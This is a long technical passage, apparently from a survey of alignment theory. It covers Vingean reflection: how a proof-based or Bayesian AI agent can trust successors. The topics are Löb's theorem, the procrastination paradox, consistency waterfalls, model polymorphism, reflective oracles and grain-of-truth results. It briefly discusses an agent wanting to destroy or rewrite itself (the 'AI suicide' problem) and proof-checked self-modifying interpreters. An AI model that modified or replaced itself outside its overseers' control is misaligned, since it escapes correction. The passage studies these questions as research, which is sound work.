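Each successor loses some ability to prove things. For example, C₀ proves that C₁ is consistent, which C₁ can't prove itself. But Fallenstein shows that the systems' proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of mathematical strength, stop decreasing after some level. Ordinals extend the whole numbers into the infinite and, like them, can't decrease forever.

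Fallenstein and Soares extend the method from goals to expected utility by discounting the future. Suppose that having the button down is worth 1 on day one, ½ on day two, ¼ on day three and so on, up to a total of 2. Days before someone presses it are worth nothing. An agent that presses the button at once has earned 1½ by the end of day two. An agent that waits can earn at most 1, because that is the total value of all the days after day one. A two-day calculation thus refutes the claim that waiting is at least as good, so no consistent system containing PA can prove it. The same approach works for other choices if the agent can compute the rewards and their discounted total is finite. A finite calculation can then refute any false claim that one action is at least as good as another.

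Logicians had already found computable sequences of sound theories that each prove the next consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits this result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, and sets out how much more each theory could prove about the next. A theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that some number passes a given mechanical check, such a number exists. There are computable sequences of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next 1-consistent, but there are none for 2-consistency, a stricter standard. Some definitions of the problem do allow sequences that no computer can generate, but an agent that has to write its successor's axioms can't use them.

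Łełyk and Walsh's result is about theories, but it suggests that an agent could trust its successor with more goals than the consistency waterfall allows. If every agent searches for proofs for a limited time each day, then "somebody presses the button on some day" means that some number passes a mechanical check. A 1-consistent theory proves such a statement only if it is true. Agents using these theories could therefore accept some of their successors' proofs that somebody will press the button, and those proofs couldn't lead every agent to keep waiting.

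### A proof for every number of nights

Both waterfalls require a successor to use a different system from its parent. Fallenstein's other approach, parametric polymorphism, lets them share one. It adds a symbol κ to PA, standing for a whole number whose value the axioms leave open. In outline, the resulting system M has these extra axioms, for every formula φ:

> If κ is greater than 0 and M proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

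M is sound for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. If κ is 1, they are true if M's theorems hold when κ is 0, which they do. If κ is 2, they are true if the theorems hold when κ is 1, and so on. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle because the axioms only let M infer φ(κ − 1), not φ(κ), from the fact that M proves φ(κ).

For the greenhouse agent, this loss of one matches the passing of one night. Suppose the agent may act only when M proves that the greenhouse will stay warm tonight and for κ nights after that. Tomorrow's agent will have the same rule, so whatever it does, M will have proved that the greenhouse stays warm tomorrow night and for κ nights after that. Today's agent has to reduce the number by one, so it can rely on tomorrow night and κ − 1 nights after that. These are the κ nights after tonight, and it checks tonight for itself, so its own rule is met.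 Today's agent can therefore approve a successor with exactly the same rule and proof system. Since κ could be any number, one proof covers every number of nights. The name comes from this, because polymorphic code in programming works for many kinds of input. Researchers later called the approach model polymorphism.

Agents of this kind press the button. Their goal would be for somebody to press it today or in the next κ days. A proof that waiting is fine would have to hold for every value of κ, including 0, which requires somebody to press the button today. However, the agent can't pursue goals that don't fit this countdown, and it can trust another agent like itself only when the other agent's task begins later than its own.

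### The naturalistic principle

The consistency waterfall and model polymorphism avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Demski (2015), in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, reports that participants in a MIRI workshop that summer were still dissatisfied with these approaches but had trouble saying why. One group of concerns was based on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle, which requires an agent to reason about itself as it does about any other part of the world.

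An agent that relies only on proofs it has checked itself breaks this principle. Weaver's machine M, for example, had to recheck its assistant's proof line by line, although it would have used the same proof right away if M had found the proof itself. Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) describes this as treating proofs the agent has checked itself differently from proofs checked elsewhere.

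The Vingean principle concerns whether trust in a successor depends on knowing its actions in advance. In discussions on LessWrong, Wei Dai proposed a solution that respects this principle but breaks the naturalistic one. It uses quining, which gives a program a complete description of its own source code. The agent mentions its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, but it has different rules for ordinary actions and for modifying itself. Suppose that the greenhouse agent could either overwrite its own program or load the new program onto a second computer and switch itself off. Either way, the same program would end up in charge of the greenhouse. But an agent with a special rule for self-modification might approve the first plan and have no way to justify the second, because it doesn't recognise the second computer as itself.

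### Three harder tests

The workshop participants turned their dissatisfaction into three problems.

In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computation. It sees a copy of itself that has already settled on an action in a situation that is the same in every relevant respect. The agent can prove that the copy takes only actions that the copy has proved safe, so it should seemingly be able to save time by taking the same action. An agent in a waterfall can't do this, because it trusts only the next system and an exact copy uses the agent's own. Demski notes that it could imitate a successor if one were available. A polymorphic agent trusts copies with future decisions but not with the one it faces now. From its copy's proof about tonight and the next κ nights, it can infer only that the greenhouse will stay warm tonight and for κ − 1 nights after that, which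 is one night fewer than it needs.

The notebook problem is about trusting one's past self. An agent running out of memory proves a difficult statement and writes it in a notebook. A week later it needs the statement again. It knows it would have written the statement down only after proving it, but a proof that a proof exists isn't enough for it to conclude that the statement is true. Most of the designs fail here too. A waterfall agent can rely only on systems further along the sequence, but the notebook contains the work of an earlier agent or the same one. A polymorphic agent can use the statement only if κ is greater than 0, but it needs a plan that also works when κ is 0.

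The third problem, "AI suicide", arises when an agent with a strict safety requirement examines its own code, finds that it can't prove it will be safe in the future, and so wants to destroy itself. A waterfall agent can instead replace itself with a slightly modified version. A small change to its software could be enough, but it would want to make such a change every time it looked at its own code. A polymorphic agent can leave itself as it is. Yudkowsky argued that this solves the problem only technically, because the agent trusts its later self only for being later. It still wants its successors to differ from itself, but only in a way that the passing of time already ensures.

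### Acting on "it is provable"

Weaver's rule solves the notebook problem by letting an agent act on "A is provable" as if it had proved A. The agent learns from the notebook that a proof of A exists, which is enough for it to act. The extended version also accepts "it is provable that A is provable", and so on for any number of layers, so the agent can copy the statement from one notebook into another.

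The rule fails when the agent doesn't know how many layers there are. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a hypothetical theorem prover that displays A as soon as it has a proof of A, or a proof that A is provable, or a proof with any higher number of layers. An agent that sees A on the display knows that the prover found one of these proofs but not which one, and the rule doesn't let it act on that. If the prover also displayed the number of layers, the agent could use the result. An agent that watches a copy of itself has the same problem, because it sees what the copy does but not how many layers were in the copy's proof. The rule also doesn't solve the original problem of approving a successor, because the successor's future proofs could have any number of layers.

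Weaver shows that even two possibilities can cause trouble. An agent might prove "A, or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Either half alone would permit the action, but the combined statement doesn't. Telling the agent to ignore the words "it is provable that" wherever they occur would make it accept false statements. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1", which is Gödel's theorem. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

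His own solution adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. An agent can prove that all its theorems are assertible without being able to infer that they are true, and it may act on "A is assertible" as if it were A. The predicate's rules make A assertible if A either holds or is provable, so "A, or A is provable" is now enough for the agent to act.

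Weaver needs a further device to let an agent hand control to a successor. The first agent may act when it has proved that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, the second when it has proved this κ₂ times over, and so on, where each κ is exactly one less than the one before. Every agent can then approve the next, and they all use the same formal system. No sequence of ordinary whole numbers can go down by one forever, so the κs have to be nonstandard, like the number at which the first waterfall's cut-off applies. Weaver suspects that this is unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

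The table combines Demski's account with the reasons above. Weaver's entry covers the simple rule with any number of "provable" layers, without the new predicate.

| Repair | Löbian obstacle | Procrastination paradox | Imitation | Notebook | "AI suicide" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcello's waterfall | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Consistency waterfall | Passes for goals whose failure would show at a definite time | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
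| Parametric (model) polymorphism | Passes for goals that fit the countdown | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes, though Yudkowsky disputes it |
| Weaver's simple rule | Fails | Does not arise, because the agent can't rely on its successor | Fails | Passes | Fails |

### Somebody has to do the checking

A commenter under Demski's post doubted that an agent ought to pass the imitation test. Suppose that Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tells the agent that the agent is about to take action a. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that a is safe and takes it, even though a could be anything. The commenter wanted a guarantee that some particular version of the agent had verified the action instead of leaving that to another version.

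Demski accepted this and added a condition to the problem. The agent must know that its copy reached the decision independently rather than by imitating another copy. A chain of imitators also meets the condition if it ends with an agent that decided independently. Omega's case has no independent decision, because the agent would be imitating itself.

Fallenstein had made the same point in 2013 with a story about a mathematician who believes a surprising theorem because her thesis advisor told her it was true. She has carefully established that her advisor states only what the advisor has proved. But the advisor heard the theorem from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and the chain of advisors has no beginning, so nobody ever proved the theorem even though everyone followed the rules. Fallenstein concludes that in a satisfactory solution, something has to decrease with each step back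 until the chain reaches the person who proved the theorem. The strength of the system decreases in the sequence T₅, T₄, T₃, and the number of layers decreases in Weaver's simple rule. If a theorem prover displays A with the number 1585, the person who proved A is at most 1585 links back, and nobody in between has had to use a weaker system.

Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to reply that only an infinite world could contain such a chain, and agreed that the actual world is probably finite. But PA and ZFC can describe infinite worlds, so a proposed system that allowed this kind of reasoning could turn the story into a proof of a contradiction. Infinite chains are therefore a useful test even for agents that will never encounter one.

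### Self-modification with proofs attached

Programming-language research has a version of the same problem. In a reflective language, a running program can inspect and change the interpreter that executes it. The program can therefore change what its own instructions mean, which makes it very hard to prove anything about it beforehand. In an invited paper for the 2026 Symposium on Logic in Computer Science (LICS), Amin argues that such changes become manageable if each must come with a proof. A person, a search procedure or a language model may propose a change. Nobody has to trust the proposer, because the change takes effect only if its proof passes a check.

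Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the one below. The rule for applying a function to its arguments is ordinary data that a program can overwrite. To overwrite it, the program must supply a proof that the new rule is a conservative extension, meaning roughly that everything that already worked still gives the same result. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean, a small program that checks formal proofs, verifies this proof. One accepted change multiplies the numbers together when a number appears where a function should be, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists.

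The method guarantees that the interpreter is still a conservative extension of the original after any number of accepted changes. This is much narrower than guaranteeing that a successor will reach a goal. A new rule may pass even if it is useless, or harmful in situations the old one didn't cover.

The requirement that a change has to meet can also be changed. It is stored one level up in the tower, and a program can modify it only by passing the check at that level. The exception is the Lean kernel, which Amin keeps independent of the system it checks, as the one part that people have to trust. The tower therefore never has to prove that its own proof checker is sound. The questions Amin leaves open include how far one can repeat this kind of reflection and which combinations of system and check can't work together at all.

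## How do reflective oracles let agents reason about each other?

Agents that act on proofs struggle to trust successors that use the same proof system, and agents that reason with probabilities have a similar difficulty predicting agents as capable as themselves. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about its environment and adjusts those probabilities as it makes observations. If the environment contains a second agent, a correct hypothesis has to describe how that agent thinks, including what it believes about the first. But weighing a set of hypotheses usually takes more computing power than simulating any one of them, so two equally capable agents can each be too complex for the other's hypotheses to describe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, considers every environment that an ordinary computer program could produce. No program can compute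 AIXI's own choices, so these environments don't include any that contain a second AIXI.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to show that unlimited computing power doesn't remove the problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will choose, neither ever finishes. No other method of prediction could work either. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. But the first predicts that too, so it chooses tails instead of heads.

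Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players choose at random. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, and the only equilibrium of matching pennies is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2. But the theory requires an explicit list of the players and treats them as special objects, separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent to be able to treat other agents as ordinary parts of its environment.

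### What the oracle answers

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they couldn't compute themselves. A halting oracle, for example, tells whether an ordinary program will ever stop. It doesn't help with matching pennies, because it can't answer questions about programs that consult it. A reflective oracle can answer questions about the output probabilities of programs that can toss coins and consult that same oracle.

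A query consists of a program M, which should output 0 or 1, and a fraction p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no, according to these rules:

| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer to the query (M, p) |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Always 1 |
| Less than p | Always 0 |
| Exactly p | 1 or 0, at random, with any odds |

A program can use such queries to estimate another program's output probability to any precision. It queries ½ first, then ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. However, it can't confirm that the probability is exactly some number, because the oracle's answer at that number may be random.

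Some programs may run forever without output. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5. For values in between, the rules don't determine its answer, so the oracle can in effect divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion.

### The program that does the opposite

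Let D be a program that asks the oracle whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. (A program can refer to its own source code by quining.) If the oracle always answered 1, D would always output 0, and if the oracle always answered 0, D would always output 1, so the answer would be wrong in both cases.

Now let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. D then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q, and there are three cases:

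1. If 1 − q is greater than ½, the oracle must always answer 1. So q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction.
2. If 1 − q is less than ½, the oracle must always answer 0. So q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, also a contradiction.
3. If 1 − q is exactly ½, the oracle may answer at random, and q = ½ satisfies the rules.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability, and D outputs 1 with probability 0.5. If D asked about 0.9 instead, it would output 1 with probability 0.9, and the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.1.

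A program that repeats the oracle's answer about its own output allows several consistent answers. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also consistent, and so is answering 0 or 1 with equal probability. Many reflective oracles therefore exist, and they give different answers about some programs.

### Why such an oracle exists

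A consistent answer for D alone is easy to find. But an oracle needs consistent answers for infinitely many programs at once, and these programs may query it about each other in complicated loops. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that such an oracle exists.

Imagine two infinite tables. One gives, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other gives, for every program, the probability that it outputs 1. Start with any numbers and revise both tables together:

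- For a query (M, p), enter 1 if the old table gives M a probability greater than p, and 0 if it gives M a probability less than p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- For a program, look one step ahead. If it stops at this step, enter its output. If it tosses a coin, enter the average of the old entries for the two ways it could continue. If it queries the oracle, do the same, but weight the average by the old probabilities for the oracle's answers.

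If a pair of tables is an allowed revision of itself, the oracle's answers and the programs' behaviour are consistent with each other. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. Among other things, the theorem requires that any mixture of two allowed revisions is also allowed, which is why the oracle has to be free to randomise.

The argument for D can be drawn as a graph with q on the horizontal axis and the revised q on the vertical axis. The revised value is 1 when q is below ½ and 0 when q is above ½. At ½, every value from 0 to 1 is allowed, so a vertical line joins the two halves. The diagonal, where the old and revised values are equal, crosses this line at its midpoint. If the oracle could only give fixed answers, the vertical line would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

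### Two agents play matching pennies

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with a single query. Assume that its utilities lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

> ½ + ½ · (expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0)

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. The answer is the better action, or a random one if the two are equally good. E contains a simulation of the environment, including any other agents, but the agent never runs E. It therefore can't get stuck in a loop in which two agents simulate each other.

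In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads and winning have a utility of 1. Suppose the first player chooses heads with probability x and the second with probability y. The first player wins with probability y if it chooses heads and 1 − y if it chooses tails, so by the formula, its program E outputs 1 with probability y. The second player wins with probability 1 − x if it chooses heads and x if it chooses tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

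If y were greater than ½, the first player would always choose heads, so x would be 1. The second player's program would then output 1 with probability 0, so that player would always choose tails, and y would be 0. If y were less than ½, the same reasoning would make y equal to 1. So y must be ½. x must also be ½, because otherwise the second player would prefer one side and y would be 0 or 1. Both players therefore choose heads half the time, with all the randomness coming from the oracle.

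Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and actions. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Agents that consult the same oracle play one of the game's equilibria, but if each had its own oracle, one might keep left while the other kept right. The oracle gives each agent the probabilities of the other's actions, so it doesn't yet provide the trust without prediction that Vingean reflection requires.

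### A grain of truth

The matching-pennies players started with each other's source code, but agents that have to learn about each other from experience need suitable initial hypotheses. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that each gives positive probability (a "grain of truth") to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that set.

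*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. One set of strategies consists of those that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian player who expects one of these strategies does best with another from the set, so the set has a grain of truth. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best strategy.

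Their solution is the set of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, where an environment may include other agents. A Bayesian agent with hypotheses from this set belongs to the set itself, for three reasons:

1. Every program in the list gives usable predictions, because the oracle fills in the missing probability when a program might run forever.
2. The agent's overall prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of all these programs. A program with the oracle can compute an average of this kind, so it is also in the list. Ordinary programs can't do the same for all ordinary programs, because they can't tell which ones will run forever.
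3. The agent can find its best action by querying the oracle, as in matching pennies. This works even when two actions are exactly equal in value, which an agent could never confirm by calculating their values ever more precisely.

Each agent can therefore hold a correct hypothesis about a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for several agents.

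An agent can have a correct hypothesis and still not learn that it is correct. Suppose two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first is nearly certain that its rewards will stop forever if it departs from the sequence heads, heads, tails. The second believes the same about always choosing heads. The first wins when the coins match, so it wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but it never risks departing from heads.

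Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough to learn. If all the agents do this, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each agent is playing within that margin of its best response approaches 1, even if the agents didn't know the game at the start.

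### What "limit computable" means

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, another program could calculate the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether that second program is more likely than not to output 1. It could then output 0 if that probability was above ½ and 1 otherwise. Its output would not depend on chance, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would always be wrong. D avoids this contradiction only because it receives one random answer instead of calculating the probability.

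Leike and colleagues show, however, that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. This means that a program can produce endless estimates that get arbitrarily close to the correct value, but it can't determine how close each one is. For example, we can guess whether a program ever stops by running it and guessing "no" until it stops, then changing the guess to "yes". The guess is eventually right and stays right, but while it is "no", nobody can tell whether it will change.

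The algorithm for the oracle works by trial and error. It lists all possible queries and fills in approximate answers for the first one, then the first two, and so on, with increasing precision. At stage k it runs the programs in the first k queries for k steps each to check that the answers so far don't break the rules. If no allowed answer works for the next query, it goes back and changes an earlier one. There are finitely many choices at each stage, so it goes back to each stage only finitely many times. The existence proof ensures that it always has some way to continue. The answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle, but the algorithm can't determine at any given moment which ones are final.

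### Learning in a known game

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, point out that the 2016 result focused on Thompson sampling and didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem about Bayesian players. They supply one, in which each player believes that its opponents' strategies come from the set of all strategies that a program with the reflective oracle can compute. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, they eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, contrary to what the 2016 paper said.

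In matching pennies, players who care very little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian player always has a best strategy that involves no randomness. That strategy may be impossible to compute even with the oracle, so the players have to choose by querying the oracle, which can answer at random when the two actions are exactly tied.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such ties almost never happen. If tiny random amounts change the payoffs, one action is nearly always slightly better, so rational players don't randomise and never learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set contains only countably many strategies, so it doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also determines how to fill in the missing probability for programs that never stop, so it can make the two actions exactly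 equal in the players' beliefs. This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the result depend heavily on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming that all the players use the same oracle. They speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

The assumption is easier to defend when an agent uses the oracle to predict itself. Wyeth and colleagues apply their result to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them all in advance. For each action available now, it estimates how well things would go if it took that action and then behaved as predicted, and it takes the action with the best estimate. A reflective oracle lets the agent include its own way of choosing among its hypotheses about itself, so it can learn to predict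 itself correctly.

The agent may still not learn to act as well as one that plans everything. The argument that it would relies on a technical condition, roughly that an unexpected action doesn't leave the agent's expected later behaviour much further from the best possible. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody had shown that this condition holds for any set of strategies and environments. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, show that it fails for the standard choice of prior, which favours simple hypotheses. They avoid the condition by having the agent plan further ahead over time.

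In this framework, an agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent, so its own actions can be evidence about what other agents will do. When the agents in the 2015 paper play the prisoner's dilemma against exact copies of themselves, they defect because they consider only the effects of their actions. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice cooperates, because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. The prior supports this reasoning, since a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with very different agents.

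Meulemans and colleagues adapt reflective oracles to these agents and propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. A program can give the inductor a sequence of bits and query whether the next bit is 1 with probability greater than p. This probability is a weighted average over programs that can query the same inductor. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor leaves out the probability that a program runs forever instead of dividing it arbitrarily between the outputs. However, all the agents must have the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, so they can plan a fixed number of steps ahead but not over an infinite future.

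### Reflective probability

Reflective oracles grew partly out of earlier work on beliefs about beliefs. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way to assign probabilities to the sentences of a language that can also describe those probabilities. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent language of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences. But it can come very close if it uses probabilities. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, they require:

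> If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not of their exact values. Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) < ½". If P(G) were less than ½, the system would be certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were greater than ½, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. The only consistent value is ½, just as for D. A version of Kakutani's theorem again proves that suitable probabilities exist for all sentences at once.

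Agents that share these probabilities can be certain of almost everything about each other's beliefs, and no agent has to use a weaker system than the one before. But these agents face their own version of the procrastination paradox. A different agent is again in charge of the button each day, but now each agent waits only if it is at least 99% sure that somebody will press the button on a later day. Fₙ stands for the statement "somebody presses the button after day n".

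1. Suppose that P(Fₙ) is less than 0.99 for some day n.
2. If somebody presses the button after day n + 1, they also press it after day n. So P(Fₙ₊₁) is less than 0.99 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain that P(Fₙ₊₁) is less than 0.99.
4. They also know the rule for pressing the button, so they are certain that the agent on day n + 1 will press it.
5. P(Fₙ) is therefore 1, which contradicts the first step.

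So P(Fₙ) is at least 0.99 for every day n. Each agent is at least 99% sure that somebody will press the button later, so they all wait and nobody ever presses it. The same argument works for any threshold below 100%.

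## Why does trust based on reflective oracles not meet the requirement?

Early work on successors used proofs partly because logic had good tools for self-reference, which probability theory lacked. Reflective oracles now let a Bayesian agent have correct hypotheses about agents like itself, so an obvious next step is to look for a theorem about when such an agent leaves its successors unmodified.

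Demski argued in November 2024 that a theorem of this kind would not solve the problem of Vingean reflection. A reflective oracle lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. A trustor with the oracle can therefore foresee everything the trustee will do, which makes trust easy. But as far as anyone knows, no real agent can look ahead like this.

### A handover

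Suppose that an agent can do a job alone, for a utility of 6, or hand it over to a successor. The successor will choose between two outcomes, which are worth 10 and 2 by the first agent's own standard. The first agent has the successor's source code but hasn't worked out what it will choose. If p is the probability that the successor picks the outcome worth 10, handing over is worth

> 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

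This is more than 6 exactly when p is more than ½, so the first agent should hand over if its successor is more likely than not to choose well.

A reflective oracle answers exactly this question. Suppose the successor's program outputs 1 if it picks 10 and 0 if it picks 2. The first agent asks the oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, and the oracle returns 1. The agent gets the same answer for 0.9 and 0.999, so it concludes that the successor will almost certainly pick 10 and hands over to it.

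This successor compares the two outcomes and takes the better one. Suppose a second successor takes whichever outcome comes first on a list, and the outcome worth 10 happens to be first. The oracle gives the same answers as before, so the first agent approves the second successor just as readily. The first agent's approval depends only on the successor's output, so it doesn't show whether the successor reasons well.

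The first agent isn't making a mistake, since both successors deliver 10. If somebody reversed the list, the second successor would pick 2, but the first agent could consult the oracle again and would then keep the job for itself. With an oracle, the first agent never needs to understand why a successor chooses well.

An agent without an oracle does need to understand this. If it knows nothing about the successor and sets p to ½, both options are worth 6 and it has no reason to hand over. Its estimate of p can rise if it learns that the successor compares outcomes by the first agent's standard and takes the better one. That would justify handing over even if the first agent couldn't tell which outcome was better. A theorem about agents with oracles can omit this reasoning, so it may not help an agent that has to reason this way.

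The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues describe use a single query and may never learn the successor's choice. Dividing the utilities by 10 puts them between 0 and 1. The first agent then writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

> ½ + ½ · (1 − 0.6) = 0.7

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. The answer is yes, so it hands over. It seems to have approved its successor without predicting it, as the Vingean principle requires. But the program contains a simulation of the successor, and the oracle's answer depends on what that simulation would output. For a successor that picks 2, the probability would be ½ + ½ · (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.3, and the answer would be no. The agent has only moved the prediction into the oracle. The successor that follows the list still gets 0.7.

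### Backward induction and logical omniscience

Ordinary decision theory has the same defect, even without an oracle. Backward induction starts with the successor's choice. The successor prefers 10 to 2, so the method replaces that choice with the number 10. It then compares 10 with 6 and recommends handing over. The question of trust never arises, because the method has already determined the successor's action when it reaches the first agent's decision.

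The method has to plan for every later contingency before it can choose anything now. This is because, as Demski's *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* explains, an option has no expected utility until the method has determined what the agent will do afterwards. If an agent receives one of two observations and takes one of two actions on each of 30 days, the month can go in 4³⁰ ways, which is more than a billion billion. The same post defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose an action without entirely planning its future actions, and suggests that any agent with limited computing power has to be Vingean.

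People make such choices all the time. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a driver who plans a route before visiting a new city. The driver doesn't plan each step, but trusts their future self to work out the rest.

Standard theory does not allow for this kind of trust because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that an agent can be uncertain about facts it would have to observe but never about facts it could calculate. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would do.

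Suppose that Alexei believes his later self will be rational. He can then reason:

1. My later self will take whichever available action has the highest expected utility.
2. For each observation that my later self might make, I know which action that is.
3. So I know what my later self will do in response to each observation.

An ordinary person might accept the first line and need a month of calculation to reach the second. Alexei already has the results of all possible calculations, so he can't know the first line without also knowing the third. For him, "my later self is rational" means the same as "my later self follows this particular policy", provided there are no ties for the best action. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes Vingean reflection hard to study with classical Bayesian decision theory. Trusting an agent because "whatever it does will be good" differs from trusting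 it because "it will do b, and b is good" only if the trustor can know the first without knowing the second.

For this reason MIRI complained in 2015 that expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the Vingean principle. An agent that is unsure about p can still use the formula 2 + 8p to compare options, but the theory gives it no way to arrive at p except by already knowing the answer.

*Boundedly rational backward induction* (Ke, 2019) relaxes backward induction so that it doesn't require complete foresight. Its decision-maker looks a fixed number of stages ahead perfectly and combines the possible values beyond that into an estimate. If the successor's choice lay beyond this horizon, the first agent might average 10 and 2 to get 6. If it disliked unpredictability, it might choose a lower estimate and keep the job. This agent can decide without foreseeing the choice, but its estimate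 reflects how it deals with unpredictability in general. To be justified in trusting this particular successor, it would also need to know something about how the successor chooses.

### One oracle for everyone

A second defect of a model based on reflective oracles is that all the agents have the same oracle. An agent usually builds a successor because the successor can work out things that it can't, but in this model no agent can work out more than another. An agent can query the oracle about a program in one step, however long the program would run, so it can learn a successor's choice in one step even if the successor would calculate for a century before choosing.

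Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore's remark that a machine with full knowledge of its opponents' design can predict them, but not perfectly if it also takes part in the game. An oracle removes this limit for every player, which is useful in game theory, where the players are often equals. But Deep Blue's programmers had to decide whether to rely on a machine whose moves they couldn't predict, because it could search far more positions than they could. With an oracle, they could have predicted its moves and would not have faced that problem.

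The successor could still know more than the first agent by having seen more of the world. But this is the only kind of uncertainty Alexei has. The first agent doesn't know what its successor will see, but it can find out how the successor would respond to any observation.

Giving the successor a more powerful oracle doesn't help either. A reflective oracle guarantees correct answers only about programs that use that same oracle, so the first agent's oracle might give any answer about a successor with a stronger one. The model therefore provides foresight about agents with the same oracle, but it doesn't cover a trustor that understands how its successor chooses without being able to work out what it will choose.

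In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, a study of idealised agents that use reflective oracles, Wyeth (2025) similarly considers reflective oracles a reasonable model for agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. But Vingean reflection is mainly about trusting agents of higher intelligence.

### Probabilities and approximations

Although an oracle reveals probabilities rather than certainties, the trustor can use repeated queries to narrow down the probability of an action as far as it likes. If the successor's program is deterministic, the trustor can learn its choice with a single query asking whether the probability is above ½.

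If the program does involve chance, some uncertainty remains, but further thought would not reduce it. For example, if the successor tosses a fair coin and picks 10 on heads, the oracle leads the first agent to a probability of ½. Vingean reflection is instead about uncertainty like that of the driver, who could in principle have planned more of the journey but had no need to do so before setting out.

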